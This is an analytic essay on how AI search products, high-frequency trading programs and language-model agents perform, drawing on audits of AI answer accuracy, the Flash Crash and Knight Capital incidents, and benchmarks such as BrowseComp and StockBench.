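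BERT, which Google added to its search engine in 2019, took account of how the words in a query relate to each other. It is a neural network that learned language by filling in words missing from a text, using the words on both sides of the gap. Google's example was a query about whether a Brazilian traveler to the USA needs a visa. The engine had been returning pages for Americans going to Brazil because it gave too little weight to the word "to". With BERT, it could distinguish between the two directions of travel. BERT only helped choose and order pages, which the user still had to read.

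After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies began to connect language models to search engines, and in 2024 Google started placing written summaries called AI Overviews above its results. The summaries can combine facts from several pages to answer a question that no single page answers. The system that writes them also selects which pages to believe, a decision that readers make themselves when they are given a list of links.

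An agent can choose its next search based on the results of the last one. If asked how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened, it can find his name, search for his date of birth, look up the opening date and subtract. With a classic search engine, the user would have to plan these searches.

### Audits of the answers

Auditors test these products by asking the kinds of questions the public asks and checking the answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), using 30 news questions drawn from real searches. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries collected the answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them, finding at least one significant problem in 45%.

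That figure overstates how often the facts were wrong. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. In some of these, the linked page did not support the claim. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and this rate was nearly the same for all four assistants. The journalists also worked for the broadcasters whose coverage the assistants were drawing on. Their prompts asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reports where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

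The rates varied a lot between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar. The assistants did worst on stories where the facts kept changing. When asked who the pope was in late May 2025, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

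The BBC had run a smaller test half a year earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's data fell from 51% to 37%, though the samples were only 362 and 237 answers. The EBU was still citing its 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The models it had tested, such as GPT-4o, were well out of date by then.

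That study excluded Google's AI Overviews because they seldom appeared for current news. For The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), the AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had switched the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

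The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult questions built by OpenAI. Google objected that the benchmark contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. This objection seriously weakens the newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which assumes ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. It matters less for the comparison between the two dates, since both tests used the same benchmark.

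While accuracy rose, the links became less useful for checking the answers. The share of correct overviews containing something that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported. This may be because the newer model relied more on what it had learned in training and less on the pages it was given.

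The true figures are probably somewhat better, because Oumi compared each claim only with the passages Google's links pointed to, and AI systems did most of the judging. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's medical answers, used a related version of Oumi's checking tool and compared some of its verdicts with people's. In 16 of the 19 cases where they disagreed, the people found support the tool had missed. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), nearly one claim in nine lacked support, compared with one in three in Oumi's test. But even occasional unsupported claims can matter in medicine. One overview told a user to keep a child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

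### Voting questions and foreign propaganda

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and two of Google's AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test covered 63 close races and had produced 151,872 answers by late October. The questions were Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

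On those questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. An NPR story about the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), reports Anthropic's response that part of the test had used its interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

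Claude is one of the most capable language models, so its poor result probably has more to do with when and where the product looks things up than with the model's ability to reason. The tools refused to answer or returned an error for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another audit from the same year, in which the company Forum AI tested four chatbots and found factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. In Gardner's October sample, 5.1% of all answers contained a clear error. Three of Forum AI's four chatbots were also in Gardner's test, at least by name, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the chatbot versions and what each auditor counted as an error. These results don't support a single error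 rate for AI answers about elections, let alone for AI answers in general.

Few audits compare AI answers with the search results people used before, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) does. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery (Russia had shelled it). They put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

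On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A search engine could therefore pass with one good link, even if most users would never have clicked on it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search results. But the AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, though Google's summaries did better than Bing's.

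The test used only thirty questions, and Google complained that people rarely ask such things. Still, some of the chatbots' answers did more than a list of links can. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. PageRank can rank an obscure site lower, but it can't explain why a particular number is suspect.

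### What an error rate shows about general ability

These audits measure products, whose answers depend on the model, the pages the search found, and the company's decisions about speed, cost and caution. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later, after they gained live web search. NewsGuard saw this change as one cause of an increase in false answers. A product can therefore do worse on an audit because its maker has set it to answer more questions, even if the model stays the same or improves.

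The audits also don't include a human score for comparison. How a person would compare with the 91% on SimpleQA depends on how much time they had. Almost anyone would do far worse without looking anything up, while a good librarian with an afternoon for each question might do better. Journalists in the EBU study said that thoroughly checking a single AI answer, which the assistant had written in seconds, could take several hours.

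Questions about voting logistics are a better test of reliability. A careful clerk would look up a voting deadline on the state's website and copy it correctly, so there is little excuse for a wrong answer. But such care is only one part of human-level AI, and a company may be able to add it by having its search product check the official page every time.

In one example from the Times, Google's overview was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview linked to the right website, which listed him among 165 inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction. A child who can read would have found the name. This mistake shows only that the system sometimes fails to use a page it has found, and its 91% score shows that such failures are not typical.

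The overviews have also lost some of the protection against manipulation that links gave. To test a claim that they are easy to manipulate, the BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for tech journalists, with himself in first place. A day later, Google's AI answer presented him as a leading competitor. PageRank was designed to give little weight to a page that nobody else links to, but one self-published page was enough to influence the AI answer, perhaps because no other page covered the subject.

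All of these tests use questions whose answers have already been published, so neither a perfect score nor a mediocre one would show whether a system could learn an unfamiliar job. The audits are therefore weak evidence about general ability, but much better evidence about whether people can rely on the products. In 2026, reliability depended heavily on the product and the question.

### How the prediction about search turned out

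Google's founders held a version of the view that search engines would broaden into general intelligence. In the 2000 interview, Page said, "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google." He said the ultimate engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, so it could answer almost any question. He added that Google was "nowhere near doing that now", but could get closer step by step. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2002 he told an audience at Stanford that Google would fulfill its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete".

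Page was largely right about how search would develop. Language models now answer many questions directly, which no method based on counting words and links came close to doing. But he also argued that the engine he envisioned could answer any question because almost everything is on the web. The web lacks answers that nobody has found yet and much of what people know how to do but never write down. A machine could therefore be an excellent search engine in Page's sense and still fall well short of human-level AI.

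His expectation that Google would get there step by step was less accurate. The company had the motive and the money, as its annual revenue from search advertising grew from $80 million in 2000 to just under $200 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Yet ten years after the company's founding, engineers were still tuning the ranking formula by hand. The decisive methods came from research on language. Google's researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and BERT was a general tool for language tasks before it became part of the search engine. Language models developed for other purposes then became better than the search engine at answering questions, and Google began showing answers from one of them above its search results.

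Google's AI Overviews still rely partly on the older search engine. When Google tested Gemini 3 on its own, 28% of its answers were incorrect, and the company says that AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first. In Oumi's test, the overviews were wrong 9% of the time. The tests differed, but comparing them suggests that access to the search engine may prevent about two-thirds of the errors.

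Accounts differ on how much of that system the new one still uses. A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the company's AI features build on the same ranking and spam protection as ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* concludes that the overviews select their sources independently of Google's ranking. If so, the language model has begun to take over ranking pages as well as reading them for the user.

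Classic search also contributed to language models through their training data. Developers trained the models largely on text that crawlers had collected from the web. For GPT-2, OpenAI chose pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Like PageRank, this method used people's links as a sign of quality. So search engines helped bring about more general machines, but mainly through their methods of collecting and selecting pages, which don't require a machine to understand anything.

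## Trading programs in use

Classic search engines added up the judgments of people who had read the pages. High-frequency trading programs have even less to do with meaning. Nearly everything they respond to is a number, and many of the most important numbers are in the order book. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| | Price | Shares, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $10.03 | 500 |
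| | $10.02 | 200, then 300 |
| Offers to buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| | $9.99 | 600 |

Nobody trades yet, because the highest price any buyer will pay is below the lowest price any seller will accept. Then someone sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to $10.02. The exchange fills it from the lowest-priced offers first, taking the oldest first when prices are equal. The buyer gets 200 shares from the first seller and 100 from the second, who still has 200 for sale.

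Traders can add or cancel offers in an exchange's order book at any moment, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill guess in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021) that most computer science undergraduates could program such an order book after a semester or two. The hard part for an exchange is running it very fast and almost without interruption.

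### Market making and latency arbitrage

A market maker offers to buy and to sell the same share and earns the gap between the two prices. For example, its program might offer to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and to sell 100 at $10.02. If one trader sells it 100 shares and another buys them, the firm makes $2, which the traders pay to avoid waiting. The program does not need to estimate whether the company is worth $10 a share.

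The risk is that the price moves while the firm holds shares. After 1,000 such pairs of trades it has earned $2,000, but it loses all of that if it owns 5,000 shares when the price drops by 40 cents. The program therefore keeps its holdings small. When it has bought more than it has sold, it lowers both its buying and selling prices, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers. It also replaces its offers constantly. According to CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*, market makers often do this faster when trading speeds up, so an order book with few offers can still absorb a lot of orders.

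Latency arbitrage means acting on a price change before other traders have updated their offers. Suppose the order book above is for shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The shares trade in New Jersey, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. If the futures jump by 0.5%, a share should be worth about $10.06, and the offers to sell at $10.02 are now too low. The market makers' programs send messages to cancel those offers, and other programs send orders to buy. If a buy order arrives first, the buyer pays $10.02 for shares worth about $10.06.

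A trading program in New Jersey has an advantage if it receives data from Chicago before its competitors do. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2014) notes in *Be grateful for drizzle* that signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. At that speed, a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to cover the roughly 1,200 kilometers between the two places, even if the cable is perfectly straight. A microwave signal takes about 4 milliseconds because it travels through air at almost the full speed of light. Firms have therefore built chains of microwave towers, and by 2014 some were testing lasers over New Jersey.

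Outsiders could not easily measure these races because public data include only the messages that succeeded. Aquilina and his co-authors also got the failed messages, because the London Stock Exchange had to hand over all 2.2 billion messages about 350 shares from nine weeks in 2015, including orders and cancellation requests that arrived too late. The researchers counted a race wherever several traders went for the same offer at almost the same moment and some of them failed.

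The average large company's shares had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. A share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but included about a fifth of its trades. The fastest reaction to a message from the exchange took 29 millionths of a second, about 7,000 times as fast as a person can react.

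A typical race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. They extrapolated the global figure from one country's data, which are now over a decade old.

Firms can profit from being slightly faster than their rivals because exchanges handle messages one at a time. Even if every firm had identical equipment and saw the same news at the same instant, one message would still come first and win the trade. If an exchange instead collected orders for a fraction of a second and matched them together, a lead of a few microseconds would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending these races would reduce the cost of making an immediate trade by 17%. If a small change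 to an exchange's rules would eliminate a program's profits, those profits are weak evidence that the program is intelligent.

### Simple signals and very many bets

MacKenzie's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) draws on 337 interviews with traders, exchange staff and others, according to a review by the Cato Institute. He describes simple signals. Besides the futures price, programs watch the prices of the same share on other exchanges, the prices of related shares, and the balance of offers in the order book. If traders want to buy 9,000 shares at $10.00 and offer only 500 at $10.02, the next price change is more likely to be upward. A program can work this out with one subtraction or division. It has little time for anything more complicated, and some firms build their trading rules directly into chips because ordinary software is too slow.

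The signals are also specific to a particular market. In *Material Signals*, MacKenzie traces three of the most important kinds to features of US share trading that resulted from past conflicts in the industry. For example, the same share trades on many exchanges, and a program that compares prices between them would not work in a market with only one exchange.

None of these signals is right much more than half the time. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, said of its trades, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time." The head of Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm, put his company's share of profitable trades at 51% to 52%. (Aquilina and colleagues quote both.)

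Such a small edge is enough if a firm can bet often. Suppose a program makes 10,000 independent bets of $1, winning or losing $1 each time. By chance alone it should win about 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. A program that is right 51% of the time wins about 5,100, two standard deviations above chance. It earns about $200 on average and has about a 2% chance of losing money. After 100 bets, the same program would have a 38% chance of having lost money. Someone who makes ten trades a day needs about four years to make 10,000, while a high-frequency trading firm can make that many in a morning.

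A trading program that makes thousands of bets can profit even when almost half of them lose, so it can rely on speed and volume instead of an understanding of the companies it trades. An investor who buys shares in only a few companies a year has to be right about each one, and it helps to understand the company's products, rivals and accounts.

The calculation depends on low trading fees, since fees of two cents per bet would use up the whole profit. It also depends on the bets being independent. If the 10,000 bets came in 100 batches, with all the bets in a batch winning or losing together, the program would be no safer than after 100 bets. On an ordinary day a firm can keep its bets fairly independent by trading many shares in both directions and holding nothing for long, but this is harder in a crash, when almost everything falls at once.

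### The Flash Crash

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Regulators did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

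The company used a program to sell the contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to a joint report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the company had sold as many contracts in one day within the previous year. On that occasion it used human traders as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

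Tying sales to volume normally makes sense because a busy market can absorb more, but the program's own sales added to the volume. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute and the program starts by selling 9% of that, or 1,800. If each contract it sells changes hands six times before someone keeps it, those sales add 10,800 to the volume. The next minute's target is 9% of 30,800, or 2,772, and the one after that is 3,297. Sales settle at about 3,900 a minute, more than twice the initial rate, with no increase in demand.

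These figures are made up, but contracts did change hands in this way. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, who do not hold on to what they buy. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records of every E-mini trade to see what each trader had done. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

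The E-mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m. there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. Another program, the exchange's safeguard, then stopped trading for five seconds because further orders were about to push the price down too far. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said in defense of its system that enough buyers came forward in that time. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4%.

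Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Some market makers' programs stopped trading, as their rules required when prices moved too far, and this removed most of the sensible offers. That left offers to buy for as little as a penny, which firms had entered only because they had to quote some price at all times. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with these offers. Within 20 minutes, more than 300 different shares and funds traded at least 60% away from their prices moments earlier. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

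People still disagree about how much of this was the fund company's fault. Its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, though another analysis found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash. He had placed large orders to sell E-minis that he meant to cancel, to make it look as if there were more sellers, and he later pleaded guilty. His method worked because trading programs use the balance of buy and sell orders as a signal and can't check whether an order is sincere.

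Kirilenko and colleagues think the high-frequency traders did not start the crash. In the 2014 version of their study, they say these traders made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price just before the price moved. In the final version, they put more emphasis on their finding that the traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices collapsed. They wrote in the earlier version that someone looking at a chart of these traders' holdings on the four days studied, without dates or prices, could not tell which day the crash happened. An experienced human trader would have noticed that something was wrong, but it is less clear whether they would have done anything useful in 13 minutes.

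In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew several lessons from the episode. Simple programs can interact in ways that none of their designers expected. A program will also keep following an instruction from sensible people when the assumption behind it, though normally sound, is false. In this case, the assumption was that high volume means a market can absorb more sales. But Bostrom also noted that a program ended the fall. Its rule worked without any understanding of the crash, because the exchange's engineers had foreseen that a crash might be too fast for humans and had written the rule in advance.

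### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error that began with 212 customer orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

One of Knight's programs split large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100. Power Peg, an old function of the program, used a counter to track when the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

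In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician installed the code on seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had the counter that would have stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on. In 45 minutes, the 212 orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others.

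Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 e-mails that mentioned an error and the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. The engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) and merged with another trading firm.

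A clerk who had to buy 1,000 shares and found himself buying the millionth would have stopped, even if nobody had told him when to, because he would know what the order was for. Power Peg had only the instruction to keep sending orders, and it followed that instruction exactly. The program in the Flash Crash was working as intended and Power Peg was broken, but neither had any way to compare its actions with their purpose.

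The two incidents are not strong evidence that human-level AI was far away. They show that the programs had no common sense, which no one had claimed they had, but not how hard it would be to build a machine that did. The remedies were also simple. A price limit would have slowed the fund's sale, and comparing the number of shares sent out with the number ordered would have stopped Power Peg in its first second. Firms could therefore make their programs much safer without making them more intelligent, and had little reason to wait for programs that understood markets.

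### Machine learning and language models in trading firms

Trading firms have for years used machine learning, in which a program finds its own formula in past data instead of getting one from an engineer. It helps most with forecasts over seconds, hours or days, where there is time to combine thousands of weak signals. The extent of its use is hard to establish because the public evidence comes partly from regulators and partly from companies with something to sell.

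The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 companies for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 75% already used AI of some kind. Large general models, which include language models, accounted for 17% of uses. Just over half of all uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Almost half the companies said they only partly understood the AI they used. Most of the companies were banks, insurers and similar firms, and they most often used AI for internal processes, security and fraud detection, so the survey provides little evidence about trading. It is also two years old and may not reflect how companies use language models now.

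The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that the share of patent applications on algorithmic trading that involved AI rose from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in every year from 2020. The rise shows that firms expected to find something worth protecting in this area, but not that they trade with it. Firms also often keep a profitable method secret instead of publishing it in a patent.

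Companies' own statements are more specific. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, says it forecasts prices with machine learning and has more than 25,000 of the specialized processors used to train AI models. This claim is more believable than most, because a company would be unlikely to buy so many processors if they were useless to it. The fund manager Man Group told Bloomberg in 2025 that a system built on language models was proposing trading ideas, writing the code for them and testing them on past data, and that the firm had approved some for real trading. If so, the language model is doing part of a researcher's job, which is much broader than reacting to an order book. But only Man Group knows how many of the system's ideas were bad, how much help the system had and whether the good ideas made money.

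Some firms' claims about using AI have been false. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misled customers about their use of AI. Delphia had advertised that it used clients' data to improve its predictions, but the SEC said it could not do this.

Even machine learning in this field may involve little understanding. Jane Street, a large New York trading firm, ran a public forecasting contest in 2024 with data based on its own trading. It gave the columns meaningless labels, so contestants had to predict the market without knowing what most of the numbers measured. Their programs could still find useful patterns, much as a classic search engine could rank pages without processing the meaning of their words.

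Learned methods may make some failures less likely and others harder to foresee. A model trained on past crashes might recognize a new one that the fund company's 9% rule could not. But the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a model might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee did not report that this had happened. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data.

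A firm's profits don't show how capable its trading programs are. It may earn more than its rivals because it has better models, but also because it has a faster connection, data that others can't buy, or enough capital to hold a position that a smaller firm would have to sell. Outsiders can't tell from the profits alone which of these produced them. Some firms also profit by luck. If 1,000 firms with no skill each made 10,000 independent, even-odds bets, about 23 of them would be right at least 51% of the time, and people would hear about those firms. Researchers who give language models money to trade can at least see what the models were told and every trade they made, including the losing ones.

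## Controlled tests of language models as searchers and traders

In a controlled test, researchers choose the task, decide what information each model receives and record everything it does. They can also compare its results with those of people or a simple rule on the same task.

The best-known test of search agents is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started from a fact and combined several clues that pointed to it, each of which also fit many other things. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) quotes a question about a short-lived television series from the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another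 had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for over 30 years. Anyone given the title can check it by reading a few biographies, but finding it may require looking up the casts of hundreds of series.

The writers made sure the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. They also checked that OpenAI's models at the time, including an early version of its Deep Research agent, failed to find it.

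People found the questions hard too. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that experienced question writers attempted 1,255 of them and reached an answer to 29% within two hours. Only 86% of those answers matched the official one, so people answered about a quarter of the questions correctly.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, scored close to zero even with a browser. The model o1, which could not browse but reasoned at more length, scored nearly 10%. Deep Research, which OpenAI had built for long searches, scored 51.5%. GPT-4o and o1 scored low partly because the question writers had kept questions that these models failed.

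By September 2026, language models had nearly solved BrowseComp. OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. With 1,266 questions, chance can move these scores by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the differences between the three models could be due to chance, but their lead over the human searchers is far too large to be.

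### What a search agent adds to a search engine

Part of the improvement came from letting the model search more than once. Allabadi and his co-authors tested an agent that turned the question into a single query, opened the top result and wrote an answer. This agent and two commercial systems from Anthropic and Google all failed to solve any of 60 BrowseComp questions. The researchers then changed the agent to split the question into smaller ones, read several pages for each and use what it found to decide what to look up next. The new version solved 10%.

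The model matters more than the search engine it uses. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested various models on 830 of the questions but replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. This made it possible to change only the search tool, which was either BM25, a classic keyword formula, or a neural network that compares meanings.

| | Keyword search | Neural search |
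|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 improved the score by 35 to 41 points, while replacing the search tool improved it by 14 to 21. GPT-5 still answered more than half of the questions with a tool that only matches words. That tool uses a narrow, decades-old keyword formula, so most of that success must come from how the model chooses what to search for and interprets the results.

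### Searching or remembering

A model can also answer a search question from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without a search tool, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. When models did search, more than half of their queries contained their own guesses rather than leads from pages they had found.

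In another experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. MiniMax M2.5 then scored 8%, much lower than its score without a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that the models mainly use search to confirm what they already believe. The misleading documents probably explain some of the drop, since a person could also lose confidence in a correct hunch after reading 20 pages that point elsewhere. A knowledgeable librarian also guesses first and checks afterwards. But a high score on such questions doesn't show how well a model finds things it has never heard of.

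Citing Anthropic, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers to the BrowseComp benchmark have appeared in public data. A newer model may have seen some of them in training.

LiveBrowseComp contains 335 questions, written by people, that depend on something published in the previous 90 days and not widely reported. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. Human searchers needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones, so the lower scores were not simply due to harder questions.

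EvoBrowseComp has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models wrote them using facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model when the test came out in June, scored 46.2% with search and 9.0% without. People with a browser and no AI assistance solved 22% within two hours. The researchers checked a sample of the questions by hand and found flaws in about 12%, so even a perfect searcher would probably score below 100%.

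The model's lead over people was therefore much smaller on fresh facts, but still about two to one. These questions require planning, such as dropping an unproductive line of search. They also favor machines, because they reward patience and fast reading. Like the audits of search products, the tests use only questions with published answers, so they can't show whether a model would notice that a question rests on a mistake or could work out what is worth looking up.

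### How long a trader needs to prove skill

Unlike a search agent's answer, which is right or wrong, a trader's profit may be due to skill or luck. The Sharpe ratio compares the profit with how much it fluctuates. It is a strategy's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, divided by the standard deviation of these excess returns (the volatility). A strategy that beats the safe investment by 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

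The t-statistic measures how far an average is from zero compared with its likely error. After T years, the likely error of the average return is the volatility divided by √T. This gives a simple rule:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which a strategy with no edge reaches by luck about 2% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t of 0.5 after one year, 1 after four years and 2 after 16 years.

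Using daily returns instead of yearly ones doesn't shorten the time needed to reach t = 2. Having about 252 observations a year instead of one raises t by a factor of √252, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller by the same factor. Making more independent bets does shorten the time, which is how a high-frequency trading program can reach t = 2 in a single morning. A language model that buys a few stocks each week makes far fewer bets, and many of them win or lose together because they move with the whole market.

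### Short tests and long ones

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models a simulated $100,000 each to trade 20 large US stocks for 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Each day, the model received prices and recent news, requested financial data on companies it selected, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold each stock. For comparison, splitting the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and holding them earned 0.4%.

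The paper says that most models struggled to beat the simple portfolio, but its results show that 8 of the 13 earned more on average over three runs, with the best returning 2.5%. These results look a lot like luck, however. Over 82 days, a strategy needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 to reach t = 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In separate tests, every model did worse than the simple portfolio from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Its returns in three runs over the same days had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, more than the gap between the best model and the simple portfolio. The simulation also left out trading costs.

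Live contests avoid the problem of memory, since future prices can't be in a model's training data, but they are usually even shorter. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the startup Nof1, six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two and a half weeks in autumn 2025. Two made money and four lost money. A model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach t = 2 in that time, so the results don't show which model trades best, though they do show that a model can run a trading account by itself.

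*LiveTradeBench* (2025) covers 50 days of live trading in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models that did well in one market did not do well in the other, and a high rank as a chatbot did not predict good returns. This could mean that trading is a specialized skill, but if luck decided most of the results, one would also expect success in one market not to predict success in the other.

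FINSABER, the testing framework in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), uses past prices from about two decades and more than 100 stocks. Over this longer period, the advantages that developers had reported for their language-model strategies shrank considerably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions two flaws in earlier tests that would explain such a result: they used short periods in which the market was rising, and models had seen some of the test data in training.

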